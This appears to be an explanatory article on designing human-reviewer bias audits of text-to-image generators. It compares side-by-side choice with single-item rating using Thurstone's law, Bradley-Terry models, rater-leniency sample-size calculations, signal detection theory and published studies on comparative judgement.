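# Comparing image generators side by side or rating them one at a time: what psychology predicts for bias audits

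## What a bias audit asks of its reviewers

A text-to-image model turns a short written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Given the prompt "a doctor", it produces an image of a doctor who does not exist. OpenAI said in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its products generate 4 billion images a week. In a bias audit, auditors give a model prompts repeatedly and judge whether the pictures misrepresent or demean some group of people.

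Bias audits often use human reviewers, and whoever designs the audit has to decide what to show them and what to ask. Reviewers can score one model's pictures on their own or compare pictures from several models side by side. Psychologists have found that people often compare things more consistently than they score them one at a time, so reviewers who see several models together might notice biases they would miss when looking at only one.

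The same prompt rarely gives the same picture twice. Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt, so different starting noise leads to a different picture. The usual way to get five different tulips, in the example from *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), is to draw five noise samples and run the same prompt from each. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, note that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the noise, can greatly alter a picture's composition, its quality and how well it matches the prompt. A model therefore has a range of possible pictures for "a doctor", some likelier than others, and any picture on the screen is one draw from that range.

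Reviewers do two different jobs in these audits. In some, they only label the pictures, without giving an opinion about bias, and the researchers compare the totals with real-world figures. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hartley and Fisher (2025) generated 1,200 faces of doctors across 30 medical specialties with two free tools. They each independently marked every image as male, female or not classifiable, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Men made up 82% of the pictures but 47% of recruits in the English health service. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, twelve raters recorded the sex, age, weight, and race or ethnicity of the people in 9,060 images, and the researchers compared the results with the real epidemiology of 29 diseases.

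Other audits rely on the reviewer's own opinion of whether the output is biased. For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website where 45 users spent three weeks looking for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. A user types a prompt, inspects the images and, if something seems wrong, files a report by answering set questions about what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected output would look like. Audits like this use untrained reviewers, who have had no instruction in auditing or bias measurement but often have relevant experience of their own. Whether reviewers compare or rate matters mostly in these audits, because the reviewers have to notice the bias themselves. Seeing a second model's images would do little to help someone who only has to tick "man" or "woman".

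### Bias in one picture and bias in a set

Suppose two models, A and B, each produce eight images for the prompt "a doctor". Model A returns seven men and one woman, while Model B returns four of each. All sixteen images are decent portraits, with white coats and stethoscopes. These numbers are invented, but *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found a similar skew using strictly gender-neutral prompts for 12 occupations, with ten images per occupation from each model. Doctors came out mostly male and nurses mostly female. Complaints about this kind of skew predate text-to-image models. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) includes the example of image searches for "doctor" that returned more men than women.

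None of model A's seven pictures of men is biased on its own, since many doctors are men and even a model that drew women half the time would draw men the other half. The skew is in the set of eight, or more exactly in the range of pictures from which the eight came. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) opens with a schoolgirl who asks for "a lawyer" and gets a white man in a suit. She asks again and gets another. By the sixth picture she has learned that lawyers don't look like her, which she could not have learned from the first alone.

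Some biases are visible in a single image. Researchers use the term representational harms for the damage a system does to a group by how it depicts them, rather than by denying them a job or a loan. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) uses a taxonomy in which one type, demeaning, means casting a social group as lower in status and less deserving of respect. If a model answered the prompt "a doctor" with a racist caricature, that image alone would be reason to object, however many decent ones the model also produced. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) takes from earlier work a list of harms that includes erasure, the lack of representation of a group. Unlike demeaning, erasure cannot be seen in any single image.

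Stereotyping falls between the two. People can judge whether a single picture matches a stereotype. The four annotators of *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) did this for occupational stereotypes, such as a male chief executive or a female nurse, and they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). But one picture of a male chief executive is not a fault; the frequency of such matches counts against the model. Hartley and Fisher describe a subtler case. Besides representational bias, the unequal numbers of men and women, they describe presentational bias, a difference in how a model portrays them. They noticed that the women in their images tended to have make-up, jewellery and prominent eyes and lips. A reviewer can't report this bias from one picture of a dermatologist in earrings, and needs to see several such pictures and compare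 them with pictures of men.

### Different from each other, or different from a standard

We write $p_A$ for the share of women among all the doctors that model A would produce if we kept running the prompt, and $p_B$ for the same share in model B. The eight images on the screen are a small sample, so 1/8 and 4/8 are only rough estimates of these shares. An auditor could make either of two claims.

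The weaker claim is that A differs from B, in other words that $p_A \neq p_B$. This is a between-model difference. The stronger is that model A departs from a reference standard, an outside benchmark such as the share of women in the workforce or a target that people have agreed on. Call that benchmark $r$. The definition in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025), which follows earlier work on text-to-image systems, makes bias the gap between the two:

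$$B_A = p_A - r$$

Subtract model B's bias from model A's and the benchmark drops out:

$$B_A - B_B = (p_A - r) - (p_B - r) = p_A - p_B$$

An auditor can therefore establish that two models differ without a view on the right share, $r$. Since the models' shares cannot both equal $r$, at least one model departs from the standard, but the difference alone does not show which one or in which direction.

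*Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Choi, Chung and Sun, 2026) provides data for both claims. The study used three models to generate images of physicians who specialise in critical care for adults, 300 from each model. Women made up 78.3% of the images from DALL-E 3, 19.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 9.3% from Midjourney 6.0. Among real American attending physicians, those who have finished their training, 27.3% were women. Measured against that standard, DALL-E 3 was 51 percentage points too high and Midjourney 18 points too low. If the standard is trainees instead, of whom 34.7% were women, DALL-E 3 was about 44 points too high and Midjourney about 25 too low, but the difference between the two models is still 69 points.

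An audit's result can also depend on which real-world population the images are compared with. In Choi and colleagues' study, women made up 60.3% of the paediatric specialists Stable Diffusion generated. This was significantly more than the 49.6% among attending physicians, but not significantly different from the 65.2% among trainees. *Generative AI in Medicine*, which also compared generated physicians with American data, found that the images partly matched the present workforce but included a much smaller share of women than there is among doctors still in residency. The choice of country matters too. Earlier work had found models more skewed than American labour statistics, whereas *BAFIS* (2026) found no such increase relative to German ones.

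By contrast, *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues, 2026) mainly supports the weaker claim that the models differ from one another. Two anaesthesiologists filled in a structured form for 4,400 images from four models, and the models differed significantly in their mix of men and women for nine of ten hospital roles. For "anesthesia technician", 95% of Leonardo AI's individual portraits were of women, against 14% of DALL·E 3's. The team call the output biased, but they acknowledge as a limitation that they compared it with patterns in the literature, not with actual workforce data.

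Audits often give reviewers no standard for judging bias because nobody has one to offer. Mucher and colleagues compare their three models with census figures but decline to say what an unbiased model would look like, which they regard as a normative question. Deng and colleagues interviewed industry practitioners about running audits with crowd workers, and one said, "we don't have a ground truth either".

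### What is on the screen and what the reviewer must answer

The designer of an audit makes two more decisions, which are easy to confuse. The first is whether the reviewer sees one model's output at a time or several models' outputs together. The second is what kind of response the reviewer gives, which might be a score, a choice, a ranking or a report in their own words.

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguish the evaluation mode from the evaluation scale. The mode is joint if people see the options together and separate if they see each in isolation. The scale is the kind of answer they have to give. In one experiment that they review, participants said what salary they would pay a computer programmer. Everybody answered in dollars, but some saw two candidates and others saw only one, and this difference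 reversed which candidate got the higher offer. In an older experiment, about a dispute between neighbours, people who saw two possible settlements together said which was more acceptable, while people who saw them singly rated each on a scale. Preferences reversed there too, but both the mode and the scale had changed, so that experiment alone could not separate their effects.

Evaluations of image generators often have the same problem of changing both the number of outputs shown and the question asked. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) used one template for rating a single image from 1 to 5 for consistency with its prompt, and another for choosing between two models' images side by side. In the user study for *Towards a Multimodal Aesthetic Agent for Photographic Reference Grading* (2026), the same 30 people labelled results as successful, uncertain or unsuccessful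 and also gave preferences between the new system and each of four rivals. If the choices in such a study were steadier than the scores, nobody could say whether showing a second model's output or asking a different question had caused the difference.

Crossing the two choices gives four formats, which look like this for the doctors:

| | The reviewer scores | The reviewer compares |
|---|---|---|
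| **One model on display** | Model A's doctors. "How skewed is this set, from 1 to 5?" | Model A's doctors and model A's nurses. "Which set is more skewed?" |
| **Two models on display** | Doctors from A and from B. "Score each set from 1 to 5." | Doctors from A and from B. "Which set is more skewed?" |

The top left cell is single-item rating, in which the reviewer scores one thing at a time on a fixed scale. The right-hand column is comparative judgement, in which the reviewer says which of two or more things has more of some quality. This is a forced choice if ties aren't allowed. The bottom row is side-by-side display, whatever the question. A free report can fit either column, since "nearly all of these are men" describes one set and "A has fewer women than B" compares two. The WeAudit site has a feature close to the top right cell. It shows the output of two prompts to the same model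 next to each other, but asks for a report rather than a choice.

In practice, a rating procedure can fall between joint and separate evaluation. For *FVH-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators' safety, five trained raters scored 100 generated images and a plain-text counterpart of each from 1 to 5. The interface hid the counterpart and all earlier ratings, so the ratings were about as isolated as they can be when the same person gives all of them. But every rater scored both versions, and Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options one after another may remember the earlier one and compare anyway. Strictly separate evaluation needs different people for each option.

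### The argument for showing models together

Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Twice*, built a tool called MIRAGE that shows up to four models' answers to a prompt in one window, and they took a small pilot study to suggest that "simple comparative interfaces can accelerate bias discovery". Psychology offers a reason to expect as much. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

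1. People compare things more consistently than they rate them one at a time.
2. This gain carries over to skews in sets of images.
3. The models on display differ in the skew.
4. Reviewers recognise the difference as bias.

Therefore, side-by-side display exposes biases that a single model's output hides.

In the doctor example, the argument is roughly that a reviewer who sees only model A's eight pictures has to judge whether seven men is a lot from only a general sense of what doctors look like, and may well score the set 2 out of 5. If the reviewer also sees model B's set, which has four women, the shortage of women in model A's set becomes hard to overlook. The reviewer then reports a shortage that the audit would otherwise have missed.

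The premises concern different things, so evidence for one does little to support the others. The claim that people compare more consistently than they rate is about responses (the columns of the table), while the conclusion is about the display (the rows). Connecting them requires assuming that reviewers who see two models will compare them even if they only have to give scores or comments. Extending the gain in consistency to image sets also requires assuming that people judge a proportion across eight pictures in much the same way as they judge a quality of one object. An auditor can check by counting whether the models differ. The three models in the critical-care study differed greatly in how many women they depicted, but another three, or the same three with another prompt, might not.

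Recognizing bias involves both kinds of bias claim. Reviewers can estimate $p_A - p_B$ from the images on the screen, but they have to supply $r$ themselves. A reviewer who sees seven men from model A beside four from model B may conclude that model A shows too few women, that model B overcorrects to include them, or that the two models just differ and there is nothing to report.

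## Why a comparison can be more precise than a rating: the mathematics

The argument for showing models together assumes that people compare things more consistently than they rate them one at a time. That could be because the same person judges both things, or because choosing is easier than scoring. An auditor needs to know which, because if the benefit comes from having one person judge both, reviewers can keep giving scores as long as each of them scores every model. If it comes from choosing, the auditor has to ask reviewers to choose between models instead.

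### How choices measure a distance

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which presented one of the two models that researchers still use most for comparisons. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who judges the same two handwriting samples twice may prefer the first sample one time and the second the next, so the impression a sample makes must vary. The model covers any quality that people can judge as "more" or "less", including how skewed a set of pictures looks.

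A reviewer has to say which of the two sets of doctors from earlier is more skewed, model A's seven men and one woman or model B's four men and four women. The derivation follows Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis* and starts with the reviewer's impression of each set. The impression of skew from model A's set, $X_A$, varies from one occasion to another and is normally distributed with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. Model B's set gives an impression $X_B$, with mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$. An ambiguous set, which looks very skewed on one occasion and hardly skewed on another, has a large standard deviation.

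The reviewer picks A whenever $X_A$ is larger than $X_B$, in other words whenever $X_A - X_B$ is positive. This difference also has a normal distribution. Its average is $\mu_A - \mu_B$, and its variance is

$$\sigma_{AB}^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgement. The chance that the difference is positive, and so that the reviewer picks A, is

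$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, so $\Phi(0)$ is 50% and $\Phi(1)$ is about 84%. If the two sets look equally skewed on average, the reviewer picks each one half the time. The reviewer picks A more often as the gap between the averages grows relative to the noise.

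A single choice shows only which option was judged higher, but we can also use the formula backwards to calculate how far apart the two averages are from the proportion of many choices that go to A. If 69% of choices go to A, the two averages must differ by half the standard deviation of the difference, because $\Phi(0.5)$ is 69%.

In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, every item is equally ambiguous and the impressions are uncorrelated. The formula shrinks to

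$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling". *Equally Often Noticed Differences* illustrates the danger with three specimens, each 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before. The gap in quality between the second and third is also 1.5 times the gap between the first and second, yet in both pairs 71% of judgements favour the better specimen. So if reviewers pick model A over B as often as they pick C over D, the two differences in skew are the same size only if the sets are about equally ambiguous.

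Thurstone's law was originally meant for one observer who judges the same pair many times, but an audit usually has many reviewers who each judge it once. Thurstone thought the law could safely be extended to a group unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. Reviewers of bias could easily be split, because some may think seven men in eight is simply what hospitals look like and others may consider it a fault. The distribution of their impressions would then have two peaks, and the formula would give a misleading distance. The risk is smaller if reviewers are asked which set has fewer women than if they are asked which set is more biased.

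The other common model, which Bradley and Terry introduced in 1952, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\mu_A/s}}{e^{\mu_A/s} + e^{\mu_B/s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu_A - \mu_B)/s}}$$

where $s$ sets the amount of noise. The odds of picking A over B are simply $e^{(\mu_A - \mu_B)/s}$. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, show that the two curves nearly coincide once their variances match. When the averages are half a standard deviation of the difference apart, Thurstone's formula gives 69% and Bradley and Terry's gives 71%.

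The logistic form extends to a display of several generators. The probability of picking one as the most skewed is its term, $e^{\mu/s}$, divided by the sum of the terms for all the generators shown. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, caution that choices become noisier as the number of options grows, and they cite advice to show people no more than seven. In all these statistical models, choices depend only on the differences in skew between generators. Adding the same amount of skew to every generator therefore leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no zero point, which is a serious problem when all the generators share a bias.

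A more practical problem arises when all the reviewers agree. If all 20 pick model A, the proportion is 100% and the estimated distance is infinite. Tsukida and Gupta describe one standard fix, which is to move half a vote to the loser. The estimated distance is then 1.96 standard deviations for 20 unanimous reviewers and 2.33 for 50, even though both groups saw the same pictures. Reviewers comparing a set that shows seven men with one that shows four might well be unanimous. Their choices would establish which set is more skewed but would tell us little about the size of the difference.

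### What happens to a lenient rater

Scores have a problem that choices avoid. Tsukida and Gupta point out that a 3 from one person may not mean the same as a 3 from another. Some reviewers give high scores to everything and others give low ones, and this tendency is rater leniency. A simple model of a score has three parts:

$$Y_{iA} = \mu_A + L_i + e_{iA}$$

The score that reviewer $i$ gives model A is the true value for A, plus the reviewer's leniency $L_i$, plus noise. The noise $e_{iA}$ covers lapses of attention, passing doubts and, if each reviewer gets fresh pictures, the luck of the draw. If the same reviewer also scores model B, the difference between the two scores is

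$$Y_{iA} - Y_{iB} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (e_{iA} - e_{iB})$$

A reviewer who scores everything a point too high adds a point to both models' scores, so the leniency cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If one reviewer scores model A and another scores model B, any difference in their leniency stays in the result.

The correlation $\rho$ in the law of comparative judgement accounts for influences that affect both impressions. Thurstone gives the example of a person who looks at two handwriting samples in a generous mood and sees a little more merit than usual in both. The two impressions rise and fall together, so $\rho$ is positive and the variance of the difference shrinks. Contrast has the opposite effect, because a very fine sample can make its neighbour look worse, which makes $\rho$ negative and the variance larger. Thurstone expected contrast to be strong for greys and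 lifted weights but slight for complicated things such as children's drawings. Sets of portraits are also complicated, but that does not establish that contrast is slight for them.

Some invented numbers show how much leniency can matter. Suppose reviewers score skew from 1 to 5 and that model A's true value is half a point higher than model B's. Leniency has a standard deviation of 1.0 point across reviewers, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.7. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of reviewers needed is

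$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times V}{0.5^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference between a score for A and a score for B. The two constants come from the normal distribution, 1.96 for the 5% test and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

If separate groups score the two models, each score includes both leniency and noise, so $V = 2 \times (1.0^2 + 0.7^2) = 2.98$. The audit needs 94 reviewers for each model, or 188 in all. If every reviewer scores both models, leniency cancels out and $V = 2 \times 0.7^2 = 0.98$. The audit then needs only 31 reviewers, even though they are still rating the models and not choosing between them.

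Suppose instead that each reviewer sees both sets and only says which is more skewed, with the same noise as before. Thurstone's law gives the proportion who pick A as $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{0.98})$, or 69.3%. The auditor has to distinguish this from the 50% that guessing would produce, which takes

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.693 \times 0.307}\right)^2}{(0.693 - 0.5)^2} \approx 50.1$$

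so 51 reviewers. The audit needs 20 more people than with paired scores because a choice discards the size of the difference. A reviewer who finds model A slightly more skewed and one who finds it far more skewed both contribute one vote.

| Design | Reviewers | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups score A and B | 188 | 188 scores |
| The same reviewers score both | 31 | 62 scores |
| Reviewers choose, with the same noise | 51 | 51 choices |
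| Reviewers choose, with 22% less noise | 31 | 31 choices |

These figures use normal approximations, and exact tests would need a few more people. If comparing two sets directly is easier than scoring each of them, the noise in the difference will be smaller for choices than for scores. The last row shows the break-even point, where choices match paired scores because the standard deviation of this noise has fallen by about 22%, from 0.99 to about 0.77. The break-even cut is 20% for very small differences between models and grows with the difference, because a choice discards more information when one option is obviously ahead. If the auditor pays by the answer, choices are better even without a reduction in noise, since they need 51 answers and paired scores need 62. Everyone who chooses still has to look at both sets, however.

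Most of the gain in this example comes from having one person judge both models. Using paired scores instead of separate groups cuts the requirement from 94 reviewers per model to 31. Replacing paired scores with choices raises it again unless choosing reduces the noise. A reviewer's leniency cancels out even if they score model A on Monday and model B on Tuesday, provided they are equally strict on both days. If leniency is more like Thurstone's generous mood, it may change between the two days. The judgements then have to be close together in time, which would be a reason to show the models side by side.

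Asking each person for more scores of the same model is a poor substitute. Repeated scores average out the noise but leave the leniency untouched, so with separate groups the audit would still need 63 reviewers per model however many times each of them scored. On the other hand, the advantage of pairing depends on how much reviewers differ in leniency. It reduces the number of reviewers per model by a factor of

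$$1 + \frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of leniency and noise. The factor is 3.04 in the example. If leniency had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1.0, separate groups would need only 37 reviewers per model, against the same 31 for paired scores.

Choices do have some advantages that the simple model leaves out. Reviewers differ in how much of the scale they use as well as in how high they score. One may use the full range from 1 to 5 while another uses only 2 and 3, and subtracting a reviewer's score for one set from their score for the other does not remove this difference. Rounding impressions to whole numbers would also raise the requirement for paired scores in the example from 31 to about 36. Finally, a reviewer who gave the first set a 5, the top of the scale, cannot give the second a worse rating. Tsukida and Gupta illustrate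 this problem with a person who wants to give a 15 on a scale of 1 to 10. None of these problems affects a reviewer who only has to say which set is more skewed.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Many reviewers in bias audits, such as the users of WeAudit, look at some output and either report it or move on, without scoring it or comparing it with another. Psychologists analyse such yes-or-no judgements with signal detection theory. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* explains that this theory separates how well observers can distinguish two states of the world from how much they prefer one answer. *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, by Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, applied it to people looking for gender discrimination in pay decisions.

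There are four possible outcomes. A reviewer who reports a biased set scores a hit, and one who lets it pass has a miss. Reporting an unbiased set is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The theory assumes that every set gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of bias. For unbiased sets the evidence varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For biased sets it varies around a higher value, $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"), with the same standard deviation. This $d'$ is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer reports bias when the evidence exceeds a threshold $c$, the response criterion. The rates of hits and false alarms are then

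$$H = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-c)$$

and an analyst who knows both can recover the sensitivity as $d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$. These formulas measure the criterion from the average evidence for an unbiased set.

Two reviewers can both have a $d'$ of 1 but use different criteria. The first is cautious, with a criterion of 1.5, and reports 31% of the biased sets and 7% of the unbiased ones. The second has a criterion of −0.5 and reports 93% of the biased sets and 69% of the unbiased ones. They are equally good at telling the sets apart, and if half of all sets are biased, both are right 62% of the time. An auditor who counted only the biases found would wrongly think the second reviewer three times as good.

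When half the sets are biased and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best place for the criterion is midway between the two averages. A reviewer who puts it there is right with probability $\Phi(d'/2)$, which is 69% when $d'$ is 1.

In what psychologists call two-alternative forced choice, the same reviewer sees two sets at once, one biased and one not, and says which is biased. The reviewer picks the set with more evidence of bias, and Thurstone's law gives the chance of being right. The averages are $d'$ apart, both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0, so the chance is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, or 76% when $d'$ is 1. In the yes-or-no task each average is only $d'/2$ from the criterion, whereas in the forced choice the difference between the two impressions has an average of $d'$, twice as much. Using two impressions also increases the noise, but only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$,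 so the net gain is a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ even though the reviewer is no more perceptive.

The extra seven percentage points come from seeing a second set, not from the act of choosing. Suppose the reviewer sees two sets from the same model, either both biased or both unbiased, and answers yes or no. Averaging the two impressions reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the reviewer is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,d'/2) = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. At a $d'$ of 1 this is 76%, the same as for the comparison. An auditor could get this part of the gain by showing sixteen pictures from one model instead of eight, if the impressions are independent and the reviewer takes all the pictures into account.

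Forced choice also helps when reviewers set their criteria at different levels. If the criteria vary around the best level with a standard deviation of 1, average accuracy in the yes-or-no task drops from 69% to 64%. In the forced choice it stays at 76%, because reviewers have to pick a set whether they are reluctant or eager to say yes. The criterion acts much like leniency in ratings. According to UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a page from a course on perception, most vision research avoids the yes-or-no task because other designs are less open to this kind of observer bias. Reviewers can still favor one position, such as the left, but the auditor can randomize where each set appears.

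Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that experiments on detection confirm the predicted factor of $\sqrt{2}$, but that it sometimes fails when people have to discriminate between stimuli. Deciding whether a tone is present is a detection task, whereas judging whether a set of eight doctors has too many men looks more like discrimination. The 76% figure is therefore better read as the simplest model's prediction than as a forecast for an audit.

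The forced choice also assumes that exactly one of the sets is biased and that somebody knows which. In an audit of two real models, both or neither could be biased. An auditor also can't count hits and false alarms without knowing the right answers. Jakob and colleagues knew them because they first taught their participants a rule for who deserved a pay rise, and each decision either followed the rule or broke it. For the doctors, the reference standard $r$ would have to supply the right answers. Without a reference standard, an auditor can measure how well reviewers tell model A from model B, but not how well they tell biased output from unbiased.

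Jakob and colleagues also mention that people trying to recognise discrimination often lack a contrast case. Someone who sees an official being unfriendly to an immigrant may never find out how that official treats others. A second image generator is more like a second official dealing with the same immigrant, so it does not supply this contrast. A closer match would be one model's pictures of different groups or jobs, such as model A's nurses beside model A's doctors.

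### When choosing beats scoring

This leaves open whether choosing is less noisy than scoring. Even if it is, one argument seems to show that choices can never be more informative than scores. A score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two things carries one bit of information. Anyone who has the scores can work out the order, but not the reverse. A theorem called the data processing inequality says that processing data cannot add information to it, so an order computed from the scores cannot contain more information than the scores do.

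Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, identified the flaw in the argument, which is its assumption that people choose by scoring each thing in their heads and then comparing the scores. If people compare in some other way, their choices are new data with their own noise.

The team tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 workers to either score items or compare them in pairs. They then put the scored items in order by comparing each worker's consecutive scores, and counted how often each method got the order wrong. The table gives the revised results from the 2015 paper for the five tasks with known answers. The last column is a rough conversion using Thurstone's law that treats all pairs in a task as equally hard.

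| Task | Wrong when choosing | Wrong when scoring | Implied cut in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 39% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 34% |
| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 42% | 20% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 12% |

Leniency cannot explain these differences, because the same worker gave both scores in each comparison. Choosing was less noisy in all five tasks, but the reduction in noise was clearly larger than the break-even 22% only for circles and piano notes, where people judge a simple physical quantity. The figure for misspelled words is especially uncertain, since a change of one percentage point in either error rate would move it by about ten points. The other two tasks, rating advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, had no right answers, so the researchers measured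 how often workers disagreed. Choosing produced less disagreement about search results (31% against 35%) and slightly more about taglines (44% against 42%).

The results also changed between versions. In 2014 the team reported that choosing was slightly better for taglines and that scoring went wrong 46% of the time for city distances, a figure later revised to 20%. The revised figures weaken the case for choosing, though it still holds for most tasks. Workers also saw two items per question when choosing but one when scoring, so the display changed along with the type of response. Those who chose finished sooner, with a median of 98 seconds for the circles compared with 181 for those who scored, but each choice covered two items.

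Shah and colleagues then worked out a general condition. Suppose people make $n$ judgements about $d$ items, spread evenly, and $n$ is large. If they give scores with a noise standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, the best possible method of estimation has a worst-case squared error, averaged over the items, of

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

If they choose between pairs, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma_o$, the error lies between

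$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa$ depends on how widely the items can differ relative to the noise, and is at most 1/4. Both errors grow in proportion to the number of items and shrink in proportion to the number of judgements, so once an audit is reasonably large, making it larger favours neither method. Choices are better than scores if their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores, and this threshold does not depend on $n$ or $d$.

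The formulas give only a rough idea of where the threshold lies. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, they guarantee that choices do better than scores only when $\sigma_o$ is less than about a ninth of $\sigma_c$, and that scores do better only when $\sigma_o$ is more than about 70 times $\sigma_c$. Almost any real audit would fall between the two. *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee and Courtade) later improved the lower bounds. For two models, the sample-size calculation above is more useful.

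The team also combined several people's answers, repeatedly drawing five workers who had scored items and five who had chosen between them, and estimated the true values from each group. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.168 from choices and 0.330 from scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 from choices and 0.508 from scores. For misspelled words, where choosing had reduced errors least, scores were slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358. Choices recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. An auditor who wants to rank models by skew therefore has more reason to ask for choices than one who wants to measure how far apart the models are.

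An auditor with more than two models also has to decide which pairs to show. Shah and colleagues found that it works well to compare every model with every other, or all of them with one common model. A chain, in which reviewers compare A with B, B with C and C with D, does worse as the number of models grows. Nobody compares A with D directly, so the estimate of their difference accumulates the errors of all three comparisons.

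Shah and colleagues advise first measuring the noise of both methods on a few items whose true values are known. A bias auditor could assemble sets of portraits with known numbers of men and women, then have some reviewers score the sets one by one and others choose between pairs. The auditor would use their error rates to choose a method for the audit.

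## Do people in fact compare more reliably than they rate?

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, choosing had the clearest advantage over rating on two tasks with right answers, circles and piano notes. Careful people can disagree about whether a set of pictures is biased, much as they can about quality. Researchers who study such questions seldom have right answers to check judgments against, so they usually measure how well the judges agree with one another.

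### The same experts and the same paintings

Evaluators of image generators have collected both kinds of judgement for some time, as the Gecko team did in 2024. Zhao, Lin and colleagues ran a better controlled test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026). They had the same experts judge the same images in both formats, but used Chinese paintings instead of generated pictures.

The 150 paintings fell into three categories (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures). Five experts from fine-arts academies judged each category on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. In one format, an expert saw a single painting and scored it from 1 to 5 on each criterion. In the other, the expert saw two paintings and said which was better on each criterion, or called a tie. The experts compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. In total, they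 gave 3,750 scores and made 45,900 comparisons.

The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's $W$, which is 0 when the experts' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for scores. $W$ was higher for preferences in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, but this difference in leniency cannot explain the gap because $W$ depends only on how each expert ordered the paintings.

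The larger number of comparisons might explain some of the difference, since each expert scored a painting once for a given quality but compared it about 24 times. The team therefore turned each expert's scores into preferences on the same 612 pairs, counting the higher score as a win and equal scores as a tie. The experts still agreed more when they compared paintings directly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement that can handle more than two judges) of 0.373 against 0.306. All five gave the same answer for 42.4% of pairs when they compared, and for 28.7% when their scores were used. The coarse scale may explain part of the remaining gap. With five levels for 50 paintings, an expert has to give many paintings the same score, including some that they would have ranked if asked.

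The team also varied the number of experts. The order from one expert's preferences correlated 0.860 with the full panel's order. The correlation was 0.791 for one expert's scores and 0.910 for three experts' scores.

Neither check allows for the work involved. The experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours scoring. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, gives a rough idea of what the same reliability would have cost in scores. It predicts the reliability of the average of $k$ judges from the typical correlation $r$ between two of them:

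$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The average correlation between two experts' orders was 0.739 for preferences and 0.621 for scores. At those levels, the combined order from five experts who compare has a reliability of 0.93, and matching it takes nine experts who score. If the extra four resembled the original five, scoring with nine experts per category would take about 13 hours in all. Comparing therefore gave more reliability per expert but less per hour. The 108 hours spent on comparison were probably more than it needed, since a trial run with an AI model's judgements suggested that fewer pairs would have given almost the same order. An auditor who can recruit only a few suitable reviewers has more reason to use comparisons than one who can easily hire more.

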